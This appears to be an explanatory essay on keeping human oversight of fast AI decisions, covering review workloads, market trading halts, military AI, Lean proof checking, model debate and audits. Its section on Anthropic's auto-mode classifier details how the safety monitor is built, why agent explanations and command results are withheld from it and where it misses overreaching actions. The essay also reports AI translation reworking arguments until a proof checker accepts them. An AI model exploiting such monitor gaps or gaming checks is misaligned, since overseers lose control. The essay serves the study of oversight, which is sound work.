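A rate limit protects the time each case gets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes setting the limit from an institution's own records. For each kind of task, managers would plot daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then keep the workload safely below the level at which errors start to rise. They would also plant errors from time to time to check whether reviewers are getting worse.

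At 24 two-minute reviews an hour, one person can review 192 actions in an eight-hour day, or about 2% of the actions of a group of agents that takes 10,000 a day. To stay within that limit, the organisation can slow the agents, hire more reviewers, or decide that most actions don't need individual review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, examines several concerns, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If the organisation doesn't limit how many actions each person reviews, reviewers will keep up by reading less.

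### Holding only the steps that depend on the disputed one

An agent that stops completely while a person decides delays work that the decision does not affect. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system designed to make agents faster, tracks which file versions and running processes each step uses. In one measured run, an agent took six steps one after another, but the longest chain of dependent steps was only four. The system runs steps early on isolated copies of the files and makes the results final, in the original order, only after checking them against the real files.

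The same information can shorten the delay caused by a hold. Suppose an agent has 12 steps left, each taking three minutes. One is the deletion, and two others need the disk space it will free. The developer takes 30 minutes to find out what else uses the folder. If the agent stops completely during that time, the job takes 66 minutes instead of 36. If it holds only the deletion and the two steps that depend on it, it can finish the other nine steps in 27 minutes, wait three minutes, and then do the last three steps. The job then takes 39 minutes, three more than it would without the review.

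The saving is much smaller when nearly every later step builds on the disputed one, as when the developer is reviewing the agent's overall plan. It also requires knowing what depends on the disputed step. A program can track the files the agent opens, but it may not detect that a second project on another computer reads the same folder.

### Making reviewers think before they see the answer

People often don't use the time they have. Cognitive forcing, such as hiding the AI's advice until the reviewer has answered, is meant to make them use it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

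An early experiment with AI, published in 2021 by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, gave such methods some support. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that they recruited about 200 people online and gave them advice from a simulated AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who faced an obstacle such as a timer did better than those who received an explanation. But they disliked the obstacles, and those who gained most already tended to enjoy thinking hard, so the reviewers who most need the method may benefit least from it.

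Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. Forming a view first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Forcing may have a similar limit. A developer whom a timer forces to look at a command for 30 seconds will probably still guess if finding out what it does would take an hour.

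In a trial posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tried to direct doctors' attention without delaying them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The "nudge" showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating for each case, displayed as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three other language models.

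Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). If all of the benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the general cue from that of the traffic light. Still, the result makes sense, because reviewers can spend their time on the case they are warned about instead of taking more care over everything, as they must with a pause. However, the warning depends on the accuracy of the models that produce it, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors less careful.

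### The five-second pause

Stock markets have long experience with imposed delays, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares was down about 9% an hour before the New York market closed. It had lost most of that within minutes, and it quickly recovered much of the loss. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of them and soon began selling them to one another.

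At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, stopped all trades in the contract for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but not complete them. The price had just reached its low for the day. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

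Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped by giving new buy orders time to arrive and match the waiting sell orders. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CME designed the pause to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. The timing of the recovery is good evidence that the pause caused it, though a single case can't prove it. An official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee also warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

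Many trading firms' own systems also paused that afternoon, each under its own rules, and this made the crash worse. As those firms left the market, buyers became so scarce that some shares in large companies sold for a penny. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, told reporters that differing rules across exchanges had worsened the disruption. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) summarises a common rule the SEC approved in June 2010, which required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

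### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

People who can see a halt coming may act differently before it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's argument that traders will trade earlier and so push prices further. Economists call this the magnet effect. The effect also appears in a mathematical model described by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. In the model, investors could not adjust their holdings to news during a halt, so prices swing more as the market nears the threshold, and a halt becomes increasingly likely.

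China's stock market in January 2016 looks like an example. Under a new rule, a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. Within four trading days, each halt had occurred twice and the market had fallen more than 10%. The authorities then suspended the rule.

But research elsewhere has often found no rush to trade before a halt. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the threshold. US exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back just before these halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members operate such halts, published that study.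 The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had appeared to fall faster near the threshold, but it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that the market steadied near that level on three of the four days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

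The evidence suggests that the prospect of a trading halt can cause a rush to sell, but doesn't always. This may depend on how much a trader loses by being caught in the halt. In China, the two thresholds were close together, and anyone who had not sold before the second had to wait until the next day. A short interruption gives people much less reason to hurry. A limit on AI agents could have a similar side effect, since an agent that has learned it must stop after 25 commands might put several actions into each one.

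A halt also cannot help much if the bad news is true, because investors who have good reason to think shares are worth less will still think so when trading resumes. The fall in 2010 came largely from a temporary shortage of buyers, which a pause could relieve. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell by more than 8% within three minutes of opening, after technology shares had dropped in the United States. The exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, its tenth such halt of the year according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange also had to restrict selling by automated programs soon after trading resumed. In July, Financial News (2026) had noted that the index rose on the day after nine of 12 earlier halts, but that this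 pattern was weakening.

### Military decisions and the fear of being slower

Unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a commander who waits cannot make the enemy wait too. Fox News' *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*, an opinion article, warns that the side that decides faster forces the other into a "permanent reactive posture". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that in early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told an audience at SpaceX that winning required the armed forces to "accelerate like hell". Two executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, argue that faster decisions would also deter attacks, according to The Washington Times (2026).

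Speed matters when there is very little time to act. A ship's crew has no time to deliberate about a missile that will arrive in 20 seconds. But the case for speed is weaker for decisions about which buildings to bomb or which ships to board, where an extra hour may do little harm and a mistake may start a larger conflict.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that, during the 2026 war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was entirely false and came from an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war". CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used AI or how the error was discovered, but a shorter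 interval between receiving the intelligence and the planned boarding would have left less chance to discover it.

The other event was the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day, an average of one every 86 seconds, with the help of Maven, a system that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The likely cause was outdated data, though Maven's role is still in question. If outdated data was the cause, slowing the attack was not the only remedy, because analysts could have checked a fixed target like a building before the war, when they had more time.

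The wider worry is escalation, in which each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one. If AI systems on both sides recommend responses within seconds, the two sides may be reacting to each other before anyone has asked whether the first signal was a mistake. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that people could become observers of escalation they started but cannot control. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, adds that unintended clashes would leave less room for diplomacy. IAPS says in its policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems can cause unintended escalation even when a person remains formally in control. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines how this might happen. An AI system highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and the commander's choice narrows to that target.

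Keating recalls how hesitation helped in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of American missiles and chose not to report it to his superiors as an attack. He correctly thought it was a false alarm. The case shows that an immediate response is only useful if the warning is accurate. It does not show that waiting is always safer, because an officer who ignored a real attack would have lost precious minutes.

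Some strategists think removing the delay could prevent a war. The Lowy Institute describes a scenario by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which American ships in the Cuban missile crisis carry weapons that fire automatically at any vessel crossing the blockade. If Soviet leaders had known this, they might have turned back sooner, because the decision to start a war would have been theirs alone. But the Americans would have had to convince them that the weapons were automatic, and a technical fault could have started a war anyway.

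Nobody can count the wars that faster decisions have prevented or caused, so both sides of this debate rely heavily on scenarios. The cases from Iran support the narrower conclusion that armed forces should reserve their fastest procedures for threats that actually arrive in seconds. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that legal and ethical limits work better when designers build them into a system's workflow and escalation thresholds than when outsiders review the system periodically. An automatic hold on any action against another nuclear power's forces would be one such limit, and it would not slow the defence against an incoming missile.

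### Why delay often needs an agreement

Waiting can hurt a competitor whose rival acts quickly, even when everyone would benefit if both waited. Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose between waiting to check a decision and acting at once. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B waits | B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
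| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A acts at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by acting at once and 3 by waiting. If B acts at once, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by acting at once whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both act at once and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

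The result changes if acting at once is dangerous enough to the side that does it. Suppose it also carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that lowers the actor's payoff by 20. The average payoff from acting at once then falls by 2, so A gets 2 instead of 4 if B waits, and 0 instead of 2 if B does not. Waiting is now better in both cases, and neither side needs an agreement. This works only if each side believes the risk is that high and would suffer the loss itself. Harm to bystanders does not lower the actor's payoff, and an optimistic commander or manager may think the risk is lower.

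Where these conditions fail, somebody has to make both sides wait. The SEC could do this for US exchanges because it had authority over all of them. No one has that authority over states, so they depend on agreements that each can check the other is keeping. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but neither can easily inspect the other's software. Horowitz describes how hard it is to prove that a weapon is automatic, and a government would find it just as hard to prove that it had built in a delay. A limit on something visible, such as where ships or aircraft may go, is easier to check.

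Companies face a milder version of the problem. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, however much the effort improves their decisions. A company that adds pauses to its coding agent may therefore lose customers to one that does not, unless a regulator or an industry standard requires both to add the same pauses. The pressure is weaker when a pause causes little delay. An agent that stops all work for half an hour has an obvious disadvantage, but one that holds a single deletion and finishes three minutes later would probably lose few customers, so its developer could add the hold without waiting for competitors to agree.

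## Can another machine check what a person cannot?

Automated checking could make relying on AI safer without slowing decisions to human speed. One machine proposes an answer or an action, another checks it, and people deal only with what the checker rejects. This helps only if the checker is more trustworthy than the machine it checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do scientific research, with formal verifiers first, then executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's opinion last. The table follows a similar order, starting with the check that requires the least trust.

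| Check | What it can establish | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A conclusion follows from stated assumptions in every case | A small program, and the translation of the question into formal language |
| Tests and simulations | The system behaved correctly in the cases tried | The other cases are similar |
| Critique or debate between models | A judge found one side's argument stronger | The critic's ability to find faults, and the judge's ability to assess them |
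| A single AI reviewer | The reviewer saw no reason to object | The reviewer's judgement |

### How a proof checker works

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

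1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, with a definition of "even" such as "equal to twice a whole number".
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. It calls the two numbers 2*m* and 2*n* and shows that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Lean expands the proof into a record that spells out every step.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the record. It confirms that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem by one of a fixed set of rules.

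The kernel rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Unlike a chain of thought, a formal proof cannot leave out a step and still pass. People have to trust the kernel, but not trust or understand whatever wrote the proof. The programmer Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is right, in theory only the proof's existence matters, not its contents.

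The check is also fast. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), a newer checker called con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, which would take a person 29 days without sleep to read at one line a second. Some AI proofs are much larger. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that he succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

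### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. One referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all.

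About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts that had none. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a formal proof containing that step would have failed.

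In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes how mathematicians rushed to check the proof with his program, con-leche. They could learn that the proof was valid before anyone had followed the argument.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

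Lean verifies that a formal statement is true, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Any difference is a specification gap.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the text as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. A theorem about every *n* that is both above 3 and below 3 would be true only because no such *n* exists to be an exception. It would be worthless, but Lean would accept a proof of it.

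OpenAI's release shows why someone has to check what the Lean code states. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who assumed that the code covered the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

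Comparing the two statements can take an expert a few seconds or many days. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result so long that mathematicians call it the enormous theorem. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. At a minute a line, checking them would take 93 hours. That is far less work than checking the proof, but people still have to do it. The work gets easier as experts add reliable definitions to Mathlib. This is one reason Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that formalising mathematics badly would probably do lasting damage.

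AI systems can also do the translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. If the system mistranslates the problem, it will prove the wrong theorem, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument can keep changing it until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't match the written one. The formal theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper has to check the paper separately.

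Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. An expert can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

The gap is wider outside mathematics. A developer could ask for a proof that a clean-up program deletes nothing outside one folder, because a formal model of the file system can express that. "Nobody needs this folder" is much harder to formalise. If the formal version covers only the programs in one project, the deletion could be proved safe and still break another project that uses the folder.

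### Tests and simulations

When a proof would take too much work or nobody can write the statement to be proved, developers can run the system and observe it. The Collatz conjecture illustrates the limit of such testing. It holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) notes, but testing cannot cover every number.

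Software has finitely many possible inputs, and sometimes a test can try them all. A function that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs. With two 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

Faults can go unnoticed for a long time in cases that testers leave out. In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) examined the core of Clojure, a programming language whose code has been in use for many years. He modelled some functions in Lean and searched for counterexamples. For others he used differential testing, which runs two programs that should agree and looks for differences. He found 17 bugs for which he could find no earlier report. The main part of one data structure showed no mismatch in three million operations. By the rule of three,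 that puts its error rate below about one in a million for operations like those tested. But the code for a rare case, in which the program assigns the same numerical label to two different items, had a bug.

Proofs would cover such cases, but until recently they took too much work for most software. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program. If AI systems write most of the proof, developers may be able to replace some tests with proofs, and their work will shift towards stating what the program should do.

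A simulation also depends on what its model of the world includes. An agent can try the deletion on a copy of the developer's computer and find that everything still works, because the copy doesn't include the second project, which is on another machine. Physical experiments avoid that problem but need careful measurement. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how it had identified them showed that its success depended on whether the measurements could be trusted.

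### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

Whether a user would want a particular folder deleted is a matter of judgement, with no formal statement to prove and often no safe way to test it. Anthropic gives that judgement to another language model in auto mode, the automatic mode of its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version handled each action:

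1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do narrow types of command that the user has always allowed. Auto mode suspends broader permissions that would let the agent run any code it liked.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can undo them from a record of earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block the action if in doubt.
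4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at the same information again and writes out its reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user present, the program ends.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of commands, since a file or web page may contain text intended to mislead. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them. The classifier was worse at spotting actions that went too far when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. When given only the commands,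 it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending private data to outsiders. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

Anthropic published these error rates:

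| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, the quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one. Adding the second check would cut the harmless blocks to about 40 but let through 1.7 dangerous actions a day, about one more than before. Only about one block in six would then be justified. That would discourage a human reviewer, but repeated false alarms don't affect the classifier, and the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block.

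The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In the later comparison with human testers, the classifier missed 11%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission to take the action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the classifier may also allow a risky action when it has too little information about the user's environment, and still recommends running the agent in isolation from important systems. For example, the classifier can detect that a command deletes a folder and that the user asked for a clean-up, but not that the deletion would affect a second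 project, unless the user has mentioned that project.

### Debate and critique

A developer can confirm a critic's specific claim, such as "a program in another project reads this folder", in a minute, whereas a verdict of "allow" gives them nothing further to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this idea called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it, so that even a weak judge would usually choose the correct answer.

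Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half; otherwise it is about the first. After ten rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, and the judge can check that step without following the rest. This method works only for arguments that divide into clear steps, which many arguments about what to do don't. Theorists have since looked for forms of debate that also work when an argument sounds persuasive but is too tangled for the judge to assess.

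In experiments up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen, but helped much less when the judge already had all the evidence. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given difference in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the overseen system grew stronger.

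*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. A stronger model answered programming or logic problems and defended its answers. A second copy of that model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The score averaged how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The table shows how much the score changed compared with when the judge heard only the defence.

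| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Only the successful pairs combined a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones with a judge that checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, judges did much less of their own checking after seeing a critique, and treated the critic's view as evidence in itself. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may give most of the benefit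 without them. The critic's ability and the judge's checking plausibly explain why debate helped some pairs, but this needs further testing because there were only five pairs.

Debate improved people's accuracy too, though from a low starting point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

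After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy had started below 50%, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that is still far too low to protect a customer database.

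In most settings, weaker AI judges did not gain from debate as much as people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. An organisation that plans to use a critic should therefore first test, on cases with known answers, whether the critic makes its judge more or less accurate.

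### Does this only move the trust to the checker?

People still need a reason to trust an automated checker, but the checker can be simpler than the work it checks. For example, Lean's kernel is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and many people can examine it, try to break it and compare it with other programs that do the same job.

Even so, it can fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed Lean proof, made with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel accepted the invalid proof because of a programming mistake. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the version in use was a week out of date and had an unrelated mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Lean's developers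 had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Machine Logic, a blog that has long been sceptical of separate checkers, concluded that they add a burden without much benefit. It had no example of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had helped to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that separately written programs can fail in different places. But the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they can't be used to estimate how often a second checker would catch an error in ordinary use.

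Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it will never accept a contradiction. The official kernel checks that proof, which is somewhat circular, and users still have to trust the program that turns con-leche's code into machine instructions. A developer therefore translated con-leche into another programming language, since a fault in one set of tools is unlikely to recur in the other. For a false theorem to pass every checker, several different programs would have to fail on the same proof. Users still have to trust the checkers, but they have far better evidence for doing so than for trusting the model that wrote the proof.

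AI reviewers don't offer the same reduction. A classifier's reasoning is about as opaque as the agent's, so the case for relying on it rests on its record, which has the same limits as any other record. AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other, as human reviewers do. Suppose two reviewers each miss ten of every 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, about one action gets past both, but if the second reviewer misses eight of the ten that the first misses, eight get past both.

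Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels of AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models, although no type of panel significantly improved the group's accuracy. Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors but doesn't guarantee independence, since the models may have learned from much of the same text. A critic with related training can still help. All five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs came from a single family of models, and three of them benefited.

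Independence can also come from the way a person asks the questions. A colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours by hiding the balls, tossing a coin to decide whether to swap them, then showing them again and asking whether they were swapped. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and will pass ten rounds about once in 1,000 attempts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this principle to language models. A user accepts an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim will pass. The user doesn't need to see the model's reasoning or trust the model, but someone has to find such a check for the question.

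For most of an agent's actions, nobody has found a machine that can check what a person cannot, and the best substitute is a reviewer with different information. If two projects use a folder but the agent believes only one does, a test it writes will search only that one, and a second copy of the agent given the same files will probably agree with it. A much simpler program that searches every project in the company for the folder's name would find the other project.

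## What happens when people leave the decision to the machine, or take it away from the machine?

When neither a person nor another machine can check an output in time, people can still leave the decision to the machine or take the decision away from it. Which is safer depends largely on how much harm the machine can do when it is wrong, and on what happens if it stops.

### What people still do after ceding a decision

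People who cede a decision to the machine no longer approve each case, but they still have work to do before and after it acts. Beforehand, they set limits. The developer might let the agent delete files only inside one folder, keep it off the servers that customers use, and make it move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them. People also test the agent beforehand on cases where they know the right answer, including some where it should stop. Afterwards, they audit a sample of its actions, and tighten the limits or end the arrangement if the results are bad.

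An audit comes too late to prevent the errors it finds. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and one person examines a random 2%, which is about as many as one person can review properly. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one dangerous action is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Over 20 working days it is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

An auditor who can recognise a dangerous action will therefore almost certainly see one within a month. By then the agents will have taken about 200 dangerous actions, and the samples will have included about four of them. The limits have to keep the damage tolerable until the audit finds the problem.

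### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

In a tight turn, the force on a fighter pilot can drain blood from the brain and cause a blackout. Pilots also become disoriented or fix their attention on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, so Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which briefly flies the aircraft itself:

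1. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the height of the ground.
2. When the predicted path touches the ground, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
3. Once the aircraft is clear, the system gives control back to the pilot.

The pilot can override it.

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, and that the student had less than four seconds to live. His instructor, who was overseeing him from another F-16, knew exactly what was wrong but could only call "recover" over the radio. The student told Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he woke to that call, was confused for a second and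 then started to pull up. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had already begun the recovery.

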